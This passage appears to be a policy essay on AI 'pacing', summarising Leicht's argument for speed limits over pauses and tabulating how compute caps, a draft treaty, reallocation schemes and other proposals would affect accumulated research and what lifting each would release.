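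Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. This vagueness lets opponents attack plans that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would provide. He expects governments, alarmed by faster progress and more accidents, to try pacing soon anyway, and to use a bad version if nobody has designed a good one by then.

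Leicht opposes pausing AI because he thinks that stopping and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He considers choosing a speed different, because governments can go faster when they are comfortable with the risks. Even people who want AI to advance as fast as possible can accept this reasoning. A serious accident could lead to much harsher rules than any now under discussion, and the history of nuclear power suggests that such rules can last for decades. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may therefore reasonably accept a modest speed limit now to avoid a ban later.

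That argument depends on the limit making an accident less likely. If companies keep improving their methods under the limit and nobody uses the time to make AI safer, the limit may only delay the accident, which would then involve a more capable system. The table compares what would happen to new discoveries under each proposal, both while the limit held and after it ended.

| Proposal | What it limits | Do new ideas still accumulate? | What lifting it releases |
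|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute cap | Operations in a training run | Yes, and developers use most of them at once | Accumulated chips, and methods that work only in larger runs |
| Compute cap that falls as methods improve | Operations, adjusted to keep capability level | Yes, but smaller runs cancel out the gains | Accumulated chips and the full benefit of every new method |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs, clusters and research | Few, apart from secret ones | Chips that had been serving customers, and any secret methods |
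| Larsen and Dean's reallocation | The share of compute used for capabilities research | Yes, more slowly | Research chips, within days |
| Pachocki's common limits | Pretraining loss, with other measurements | Yes; developers use better post-training and save better pretraining | Saved pretraining methods and the chips to use them |
| Amodei's speed limit | How fast AI improves itself | Yes | The gap between the legal speed and the possible one |
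| SAFE AI Act draft | The growth of capabilities, if the government orders it | Yes, unless an order also covers research | Depends on the order |
| White House accord | Nothing about capability | Yes, at full speed | Nothing |
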